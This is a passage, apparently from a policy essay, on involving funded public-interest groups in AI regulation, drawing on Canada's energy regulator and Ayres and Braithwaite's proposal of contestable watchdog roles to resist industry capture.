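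Public-interest groups need money and technical skill to use such rights. Canada's energy regulator pays non-industry groups to prepare for its hearings, and von Knebel suggests this helps them compete with companies. Without public money, AI groups would probably depend on a few foundations and might represent those funders more than the public.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try to capture the groups too, so they proposed making the position contestable, which would let a rival group replace one that had grown too close to the companies. In AI, the rivals would need different funders and different concerns. For example, one group might fear loss of control, and another might fear rules written to protect large companies. Each would have a reason to look for what the other had missed. However, the negotiations would take longer, and every additional person who saw a company's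 confidential test results could leak them.
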